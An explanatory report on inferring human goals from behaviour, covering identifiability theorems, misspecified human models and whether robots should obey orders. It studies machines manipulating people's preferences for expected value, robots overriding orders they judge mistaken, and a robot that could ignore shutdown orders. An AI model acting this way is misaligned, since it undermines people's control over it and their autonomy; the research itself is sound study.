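When a person acts optimally, observing them in more environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about their reward. For example, if every route through one kitchen crosses a rug, watching the person in a kitchen where they can avoid the rug can show whether they care about stepping on it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that determining the reward as fully as behaviour allows requires optimal policies from several environments. The remaining differences, such as whether every reward is twice as large, don't change which behaviour is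 optimal.

More observations cannot resolve the ambiguity between goals and errors, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the person's behaviour in every situation. Suppose the coffee drinker stays at a hotel and chooses decaf in the evening. The rational explanation still fits if they like decaf there, the anti-rational one fits if they hate it, and the indifferent planner gains one more entry, "decaf at the hotel". A designer could restrict such adjustments by assuming, for example, that a drink has the same reward everywhere, but that assumption is about the person's goals and does not come from the observations.

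The complete policy also includes what people do under manipulation. If someone buys sweets after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may have acquired a new taste, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a machine gives some probability to each explanation, manipulation can have a higher expected value than leaving the person alone. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10. Manipulation would give them a new apparent goal that is very easy to satisfy, worth 100 if it is really theirs and 9.5 if it isn't. Even if the machine gives only a 1% probability to the goal being theirs, manipulation is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4 on average, which is more than 10.

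### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual way round a no-free-lunch theorem is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. "People hate everything they choose and are perfectly bad at avoiding it" certainly sounds less simple than "people mostly choose what they like". Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument runs as follows:

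1. A short program can work out the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy. For the rational pair, it only has to say "reward whatever the policy does".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes very little code, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.
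5. The true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a learner that prefers simplicity will pick a degenerate one.

The first four steps are proofs, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly. (In a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the true pair.) The fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair true if it fits reasonable human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. They argue that such a pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and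 that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour despite a very long search.

These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but the fifth step requires it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for producing it might combine people's real goals with their real way of planning. Occam's razor would then favour the true pair over the degenerate ones. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less probable than the true one.

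The same reasoning would seem to rule out inferring the laws of physics from observation. A physicist could explain the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, or by a starting state that contains the whole history and a law that does nothing. Both explanations are about as simple as the history itself, yet most people expect simplicity to favour the real laws.

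The best answer to this objection is that the true pair of planner and reward must both produce the person's behaviour and identify which of their actions are mistakes. Paying more for better chocolate is sensible, while paying more because of a social security number is a mistake, and a list of purchases isn't enough to tell them apart. If no short program can identify the mistakes from behaviour alone, the true pair must be longer than the behaviour requires. That seems likely, since nothing about evolution required the brain to have a separate reward and planner. But nobody has proved it, so the simplicity argument is weaker than the theorem before it.

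Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the rational pair in the other half. Rohin Shah, introducing a version of the argument by Armstrong, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it only suggestive for the methods machine learning uses to keep models simple.

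### Perfect prediction would not be enough

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion informally. He imagines a designer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

Designers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of their errors, so that it can leave those errors out. He therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't test such a model, because two models can make the same predictions but classify different actions as mistakes.

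Smoking shows how this can happen without contrived planners. The smoker in the previous section wished he could stop. Suppose another smoker, Bob, would refuse a treatment that always worked. He may value smoking, or he may crave it without valuing it and refuse the treatment because he is in denial about the risks or convinced that he would start again. If both explanations give a 95% chance that he accepts each cigarette he is offered, watching him accept a thousand leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But a machine acting on the first explanation might offer him cigarettes, while one acting on the second would not.

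Most people lean towards the second theory because they know something about addiction. Others would say that Bob does value smoking, whatever he thinks of it, yet both groups could agree about everything he will ever do.

### What other evidence assumes

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Empirical assumptions concern how people actually think, and further evidence could show them to be wrong. Most proposals for inferring goals despite the theorem need both kinds of assumption.

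One proposal is to watch people pursue goals that the observer already knows, as Shah and colleagues did with simulated planners. An experimenter could pay people for points in a game. An anti-rational player would lose points, and an indifferent player would ignore changes to the scoring, so the experimenter could rule out both. Someone could still be rational in games and anti-rational at home, but that theory needs an extra condition, so a preference for simplicity is more useful here. The proposal assumes that people plan at home much as they do in the game, an empirical claim that is probably only roughly true. It also assumes that they want the points. Their moves alone can't show this, because a player who wanted to lose and always chose badly would make the same moves. Taking the assigned goal as the player's own is therefore a normative assumption, though hardly controversial when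 the points are worth money.

What people say about their mistakes is also behaviour, so a learner needs assumptions to interpret it. Saying "I should have gone to bed earlier" seems to rule out the theory that the speaker wanted to stay up, but an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what served their goals. The learner has to assume that people are sincere and know themselves reasonably well. This is partly an empirical matter, and the evidence is mixed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's statements about their own values depended on the order of the questions, and in which people overlooked their own biases. The learner also has to make the normative assumption that what people say on reflection should count for more than what they do, which some people might dispute.

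A machine could instead learn how people judge one another and apply those judgements itself. Researchers can collect as much data as they like on how people judge, but treating those judgements as correct is a normative assumption. The judgements also differ from person to person, as with the walks past the doughnut shop, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes building on such intuitions by inferring some of a person's values from their other values. If someone cares about their health, for instance, they probably care about clean air. This assumes that people's values are rationally coherent. Whether they are is an empirical question, but treating a value that doesn't fit as an error is a normative step.

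Looking inside the brain might help distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely combination can beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence, and Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be trusting his confidence. Her move is the same either way, but an observer who could follow her reasoning might tell which goal she had by whether she calculated from the cards or read Bob's manner.

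This works only if the observer knows what each part of the calculation stands for, which is hard to establish empirically in a real brain. Even a complete program may not be enough to identify the goal. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another button. The switch may coerce an agent that always wanted the first button, free one that always wanted the second, or change what the agent wants. All three descriptions fit, even though the agent's entire program is known. Brain evidence therefore needs a normative assumption about which internal process counts as the person's goal, and without one, a scan that found a strong craving in Bob's brain would not show whether anyone should give him a cigarette.

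Research on planning can also limit which errors are plausible. On one theory, many apparent biases are sensible ways to save mental effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests building this theory into models of humans so that the models don't have to treat every conceivable error as equally likely. The theory's claims about mental effort are empirical, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it is enough to separate goals from errors. This is partly because it could redefine biases as optimal behaviour in the environments where people evolved, which would assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

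None of this makes goal inference hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple normative assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest. But good predictions can't show that those assumptions are right. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong contrasts his approach with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, which treats things as rational agents when this helps to predict them. Armstrong attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, and this needs a different justification.

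### Perhaps there is no single goal to find

Under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a person can still have a true reward function, even though behaviour can't reveal it. A more radical objection is that there may be no such function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single number for each outcome describes people's values poorly, however good the data.

The first problem is that preferences may be *incomplete*. Someone choosing between a job near her parents and a better job abroad may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a small pay rise at the local job would make her prefer it. But she may still be just as torn, even though she would take the local job with the pay rise over the same job without it.

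No reward function fits this pattern under the Boltzmann rule. Suppose that beta is 1 and that, when forced to choose, she picks the local job over the job abroad half the time, with or without the pay rise. Both versions of the local job must then have the same reward as the job abroad, and so as each other. But if she picks the local job with the pay rise over the one without it 95% of the time, their rewards must differ by 2.94. Changing beta changes the size of that difference but doesn't remove the contradiction.

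Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose at random and later reverse herself. A learner that assumes she can compare any two options will then take her for irrational. They note that evaluators of language models usually have to prefer one of two answers and can't say that the answers are incomparable. Some of what a learner treats as human error may therefore come from questions that force a choice.

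People may also *construct* their preferences, working out what they want as they answer. Someone asked about pensions may be thinking for the first time about how they want to live at 70, and a differently worded question could lead them to a different answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with a machine can shape what people want. A machine judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by changing those preferences.

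Finally, values may be *incommensurable*, with no common scale on which to weigh them. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes this view from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality can conflict with no correct way to trade one against the other. On this view, assuming a utility function at all is a normative commitment. Designers can let a machine keep several separate scores, but Spizzirri replies that the machine must eventually act, so it has to weigh the scores, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. His argument depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but unproved. People do trade such values against each other when they have to, and philosophers disagree about whether this shows that a common scale exists.

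### Reward as a useful approximation

Researchers can infer rewards without believing that people have reward functions in their heads. Rawat and Rust accept that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and see this as a problem shared by economics and machine learning. They still consider inferred rewards useful for making predictions about situations that nobody has observed.

Their largest example is Google Maps. Researchers inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, capturing how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. According to Rawat and Rust, the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Few people choose a route because they want to be late, and most can say how many extra minutes they would accept for a quieter road. Engineers therefore don't need to take degenerate explanations of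 these trips seriously, although such explanations are possible in principle.

The critics largely agree about cases like this. Christiano thinks goal inference works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call rational choice theory "wildly successful" as an assumption, and accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure their values on a single scale. Spizzirri says a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool that has a limited job and is monitored from outside.

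Rawat and Rust give a second example that is closer to the disputed cases. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for economists to observe directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars, then used those preferences to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. If Denmark adopted the change, later figures could test the predictions about revenue and emissions. The claim that people would be better off is harder to test, because it treats their car purchases as evidence of what is good for them. Someone who regards some of those purchases as mistakes could reject that claim and still accept every other number in the study.

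## What a wrong model of the person costs

Even designers who make sensible assumptions about how people err will get some of the details wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers can tell real human data apart from data simulated with the standard human models. They doubt that anyone will build a perfect model, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. In practice, it therefore matters whether the inferred goal is still close to correct when the model is slightly wrong.

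### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a large error in the reward. They measure the error in the model by its *KL divergence* from the truth, which is the average of

log(true probability of the action / probability the model gives it)

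over the actions the person really takes. It is zero when the two agree.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, which we can picture as a dial setting for the strength of tea. The person prefers some strength θ, and a setting a has the reward a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), which is highest when a equals θ. The robot assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational with beta = 1. The actual people in the example fit this model, except that those who prefer the very weakest tea are a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose a setting in a tiny range at the strong end of the dial.

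If the strip is a trillionth of the dial's length, someone who likes weak tea lands in it about once in 1,700 tries, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But if the robot's only observation falls in the strip, the robot infers that the person likes the strongest tea, even though, given the exception, a preference for weak tea explains the observation far better. The inferred θ is close to 1, while the true θ is close to 0. Narrowing the strip can make the model's error arbitrarily small without changing this result.

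The general theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings. In each case, some true human model lies within the chosen KL divergence of the assumed one and still makes the squared error in the reward more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the true model has to differ from the assumed one exactly at the recorded actions. The recordings are also unrepresentative. Each recorded action is the person's single most likely one, but the person hardly ever chooses anything near it. A robot that recorded thousands of the person's settings would detect a tendency towards weak tea.

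### A condition that limits the damage

The same paper proves a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

The KL divergence here is an average over the situations the person encounters. The result requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that as the reward's parameters change, the log-probability of each action follows a curve that bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, and so has only one peak.

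With unlimited data, a short argument shows why this helps:

1. The robot picks the reward that gives the person's behaviour the highest average log-probability. Because the curve bends downwards, this average is lower at the true reward, by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards.
2. No model can give the behaviour a higher average log-probability than the true model does.
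3. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most the gap between the true model and the assumed one at the true reward. That gap is the KL divergence.

How tightly this limits the error depends on c. For a Boltzmann choice between tea and coffee with beta = 1, c is the smallest possible value of P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing tea. If the two rewards differ by at most 1, c is about 0.20, and a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the squared error to 0.10. If they can differ by 5, c drops to about 0.007 and the limit rises to 3.0, which allows an error of up to 1.7. Someone who nearly always picks the same drink reveals little about how strongly they prefer it, so a slightly wrong model can lead to a larger error in the inferred preference.

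Strong log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Suppose a café serves tea worth θ and coffee worth 10 − θ, and the bar next door serves juice worth 6. A sensible customer goes to the café only if θ is below 4 or above 6, so the probability of going there has two peaks as θ varies. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem with the same structure.

They also derive upper limits on the KL divergence for people who misjudge what their actions will do and for people who care too little about later rewards. Both limits grow in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. In a grid with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a *discount factor* of 0.98, a reward keeps 98% of its value for each step of delay. If the person's real discount factor is 0.97, the formula allows a KL divergence of up to 500. The limits show that a smaller bias is safer, but not how small it must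 be to be safe.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask what a robot can be sure of with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. The robot assumes the person follows model f, but the person follows g. The robot sees the policy that g produces from the true reward, then looks for a reward that would produce the same policy under f. They call f *robust* to g if every reward the robot could find is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that this holds when the person does follow f, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

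Two rewards can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same best policies, or in a strong sense, if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose tea is worth 1 to someone, coffee 0.5 and water 0, but some bias leads them to pick tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%. A Boltzmann robot correctly infers that tea is best but wrongly infers that water is better than coffee, so its inferred reward is equivalent to the true one only in the weak sense. If there were no tea, the robot would choose water when the person would be better off with coffee.

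| Assumed model | Finds the right best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only beta is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | The person's policy fits some reward with the same best policies | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

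In the last model, the person balances reward against keeping their choices varied, and takes into account that their later choices will be varied too.

If the designer only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann model can therefore be quite wrong about the person and still work. This doesn't hold when the person has a strong habit or the labels on the tins have been swapped, because the best action is then no longer the most likely one.

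With unlimited data, a wrong beta only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which changes no rankings. This result is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that too high a beta did real harm, because their learner had very little feedback.

### When almost right is not close enough

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance between rewards, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are mostly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward achieves close to the best possible result under the other.

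Neither the Boltzmann nor the maximum-entropy model is robust to small changes in behaviour. When beta is 1, someone who prefers tea by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75% of the time. The policies are almost identical, but the rewards are opposites, a distance of 1 apart. Excluding rewards with small numbers doesn't help, because the choices would be the same if tea were worth 100.01 and coffee 100.

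The mistake in this example does little harm, because the person barely cares which drink they get and loses only 0.01. The distance counts it as a total failure because it measures losses relative to the most that the person could gain or lose.

Their result about discounting is more worrying. Suppose walking home directly is worth 1 to a person, and walking home through a park is worth 0. The person's discount factor is 0.90, but the robot assumes 0.88. The robot could then infer a reward that gives −88 for entering the park and 100 for leaving it on the next step. Under the robot's assumption, the park is worth −88 + 0.88 × 100 = 0, so this reward perfectly explains why the person walks home directly. With the correct discount factor, the park is worth −88 + 0.90 × 100 = 2, so a machine that optimised this reward with that factor would send the person through the park.

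The same trick works for any difference between the two discount factors, because the designer of the example can make the charge and the payment as large as necessary. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. In their second, they proved that in any world where actions affect what happens next, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however close the two factors are.

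A similar problem arises if the robot is wrong about what actions do. Suppose that pressing "right" on a slippery floor moves a person straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the robot can't tell them apart from behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where "right" always moves the person straight right, pressing it earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

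These results seem to clash with the limits from Hong and colleagues, which shrink steadily as the discount factor or the dynamics become more accurate. The results differ because the papers allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, which excludes rewards like the 88-and-100 one. Skalse and Abate allow any reward and count a model as fragile if it fails for even one pair of rewards. They object that the data rarely determine a single reward, and that the squared distance between rewards is a poor measure because doubling a reward changes the distance but not the goal.

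Both sets of proofs can be right, so a designer has to judge which rewards are plausible. A huge negative reward followed by a huge positive one is a strange way to explain a walk home, and a prior that favours small, simple rewards would give it little weight. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions could remove some of their counterexamples, as long as they don't exclude the true reward. They recommend inspecting learned rewards, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and planning in ways that allow for errors in the reward.

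### Tests with known biases

Hong and colleagues tested whether the alarming theorem or the reassuring one better describes the effects of ordinary biases. They began with three 8-by-4 grids containing lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The robot knew everything except the goal's value, which it had to pick from 64 options between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, so they headed for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping place.

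In every grid, a small divergence between the true and assumed policies led to a small error in the inferred reward. The divergence also predicted this error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour much more in one grid than in the others.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

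Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten, then gave the robot a series of models that mixed this network with a near-optimal player. As the share of the human network rose, the error in the inferred location fell.

This is good evidence that ordinary biases need not cause disasters, but it is an easy test of better modelling. Each model in the series mixed the old model with the correct one, so every step moved towards the truth. A psychologist who adds a newly discovered bias to a model can't be sure of doing the same. The robot also had to infer only one number.

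Chan and colleagues compared a robot that knew a simulated person's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with beta = 10. They scored each robot by its *log loss*, −log(probability it gives to the true reward). By this measure, a robot with the wrong model could do worse than one that made no inference at all.

In the coffee example, a robot that keeps its even odds has a log loss of 0.69. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with beta = 2 and the robot uses that model, one observation reduces the average loss to 0.37. If swapped labels make the person behave as though beta were −2 while the robot still assumes 2, the average loss rises to 1.89, because the robot usually gives the wrong drink a high probability.

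In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann robot assumes they saw both and infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

The robot did not always need an exact model, however. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than the Boltzmann default. The robot even did better than the default when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply. Both lead people to favour nearby rewards, so a robot using either model does not infer that people dislike a distant reward just because they neglect it.

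### Robots that expect to be taught

A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) pairs literal and pedagogic people with robots that expect one kind or the other. Milli and Dragan call a robot that expects pedagogic people "pedagogic", while other researchers call it "pragmatic".

Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain that the grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong if the person was in fact literal,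 didn't mind the grass and took the pavement by chance.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot responds to that person in the best possible way. With a literal robot, pedagogic people by definition do at least as well as literal people. Literal people, in turn, do at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the one that responds best to them. A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, so if the robot has to be wrong about the person, it is safer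 for it to be literal.

They tested this on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Each person moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone earned two cents a point. Some people knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. Others earned money only for their own moves.

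As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot's model of teaching came from cognitive science research, and its settings were chosen to match these same demonstrations.

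Milli and Dragan found some evidence that people differ in how pedagogic they are, which hurts the pedagogic robot more than the literal robot. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person is made no difference. They also found that a human model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

A model can predict people's behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring their goals. Suppose someone who wants coffee reaches for it 60% of the time, someone who wants tea reaches for coffee 40% of the time, and both use their right hand 99% of the time. One model gives the right probabilities for the drinks but gives each hand a 50% chance. Another gives the right probabilities for the hands but swaps the 60% and the 40%. The second model predicts behaviour much better because hand use is so regular, yet it treats every reach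 for coffee as evidence that the person wants tea, and every reach for tea as evidence that they want coffee. This is consistent with the limit that Hong and colleagues prove, since a lower KL divergence reduces the largest possible error but the actual error can still go up.

### Mistaking the person's options

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person has. Skalse and Abate report that Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied these errors in 2020, building on the framework of Jeon and colleagues, and found that the errors can be catastrophic.

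If the tea tin is empty in the earlier coffee example, with beta = 2, and the robot doesn't know it, the person takes coffee whichever drink they want. The robot grows more confident every morning that they want coffee, but the correct probability stays at 50%.

Leaving out an option can be much less harmful. Suppose the kitchen also has cocoa, worth 0 to this person, and the robot has overlooked it. Someone who wants coffee takes it 79% of the time instead of 88%, and someone who wants tea takes coffee 11% of the time instead of 12%. The ratio between the two probabilities is the same, so the robot's conclusion is still correct. The robot has a problem only if the person takes the cocoa, to which its model assigns zero probability.

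This ratio explains much of the difference between mild and severe mistakes. A robot can infer the right goal even if its model is wrong about how often people do something, as long as the model is right about how much more likely the behaviour is under one goal than under another. Underestimating beta makes the ratio less extreme, so the robot learns more slowly. A robot that thinks there is tea in the empty tin sees evidence where there is none, and one that doesn't know the labels were swapped takes evidence for one goal as evidence for the other.

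### From small grids to language models

Most of these experiments took place in small simulated worlds, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check the answer. The errors may be much larger or smaller in systems that learn from people's judgements of text.

Some mistakes should matter less when people compare a language model's answers. Evaluators usually see complete answers, so errors about discounting or the results of later actions don't arise in the same way. These errors return when the model carries out a long task and people judge individual steps. The evaluator's options are also usually known because both answers are on the screen, but someone who reads only the first paragraph of each is choosing between those two paragraphs.

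Other mistakes could be worse. In the grids, the true reward was always on a list of a few dozen candidates, whereas evaluators of text may care about accuracy, tone or length in ways that no designer has listed. The limit from Hong and colleagues is also hard to apply here. It requires a single peak, and that condition fails because a large neural network can represent the same reward with many different settings of its parameters. Collecting answers from thousands of evaluators doesn't remove a bias that they share. If most of them take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, a reward model that treats their choices as random error around the truth will learn to reward confidence.

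## Obeying an order or acting on the inferred preference

Someone who orders coffee usually wants coffee, but people sometimes give orders they don't mean. If a robot has reason to think an order is a slip, it can obey anyway, bring what it believes the person wants, or ask. Its model of the person matters most when it considers bringing something else, because it would then be relying on that model over the person's own words.

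### The obedient robot and the inferring robot

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare two robots in a simple assistance game, in which a person gives an order in every round and sometimes orders the wrong thing. The *obedient robot* carries out every order. The *IRL robot* uses all the orders so far to estimate the reward function, then takes the best action under that estimate. Two quantities describe how a robot behaves:

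obedience = probability that the robot carries out the latest order

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the ordered action

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying, since obeying yields the same reward as the ordered action.

The best possible robot has a correct human model, applies Bayes' rule to the orders and takes the action with the highest average reward over the goals that remain possible. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is never negative, because obeying is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that it obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. A rational person's latest order is the best action under every reward function that fits the orders so far, so it is also the best on average.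 If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the reward function well enough to recognise them, and then obeys only the orders that are best for the person. The robot can have a larger advantage when people make more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are poorer evidence of their goals.

In the simulations, the robot had 10 possible actions in each round. Each action had 10 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. The paper sets beta to 2, but its beta is the inverse of this report's, so the rationality coefficient was 0.5. A person with that coefficient picks the better of two options 62% of the time when its reward is higher by 1. The IRL robot in these tests used the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the reward function that makes the orders most probable, with no prior. It earned more than the obedient robot and obeyed less as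 it learned.

This robot is most obedient at the start. It carries out the first order if any reward function in its model would make that order the best action, and no other IRL robot is more obedient at that stage. A robot that starts with a prior may refuse the first order because the prior outweighs the evidence from that order.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models of the person. A wrong beta made no difference to the maximum-likelihood robot, because it only rescales the estimated rewards. But it can change what the best possible robot does, because beta determines how much an order counts against the prior. For example, suppose a robot is 90% sure its owner prefers tea, and the owner orders coffee. If beta is 2, the robot still brings tea. If beta is 5, the probability that the owner prefers coffee rises to 94%, and the robot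 brings coffee.

Leaving out features did more damage. A robot that lacked some of the features people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than the obedient robot. For example, if the owner likes coffee before long drives and tea otherwise, a robot whose model leaves out the drives will treat the orders for coffee as mistakes. Extra features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

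"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should find that it would have obeyed nearly all of them. If the share is well below 1, the robot stops inferring preferences and obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary IRL robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

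Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the check relies on the rest of the robot's model being sound. Suppose a robot can't tell decaf from ordinary coffee and records both as "coffee". If its owner orders decaf ten times, the robot finds that it would have obeyed every order, so it passes the check and then serves ordinary coffee indefinitely. If it instead confused shutting down with carrying on, it could ignore every later order to shut down.

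### Tea, tea, then coffee

A person orders tea on Monday, tea on Tuesday and coffee on Wednesday. As before, the drink they want is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, beta is 2, and the robot starts with even odds. If the person's taste never changes, one order for tea cancels out the order for coffee and the other remains, so

P(wants tea | tea, tea, coffee) = 0.88

The inferring robot brings tea, which is worth 0.88 on average, while the obedient robot brings coffee, which is worth 0.12. With even odds at the start, the inferring robot would bring tea for any positive beta, because it would follow the majority of the orders.

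Now suppose the person decides afresh each morning. The earlier orders are then no evidence of what the person wants on Wednesday, so the probability that they want coffee is 0.88 and the obedient robot is right. The table shows the cases in between, where the person's taste switches to the other drink overnight with a fixed probability that the robot knows.

| Chance of a switch each night | Probability that the person wants tea on Wednesday | What the inferring robot brings |
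|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | Tea |
| 5% | 0.64 | Tea |
| 10% | 0.49 | Coffee |
| 20% | 0.31 | Coffee |
| 50% | 0.12 | Coffee |

The robot should override the order only if the chance that the person has changed their mind is below about 9%. The dispute is therefore about whether an odd order is an error or a new preference, and three orders are too few to tell. The robot's designer has to assume how often people change their minds.

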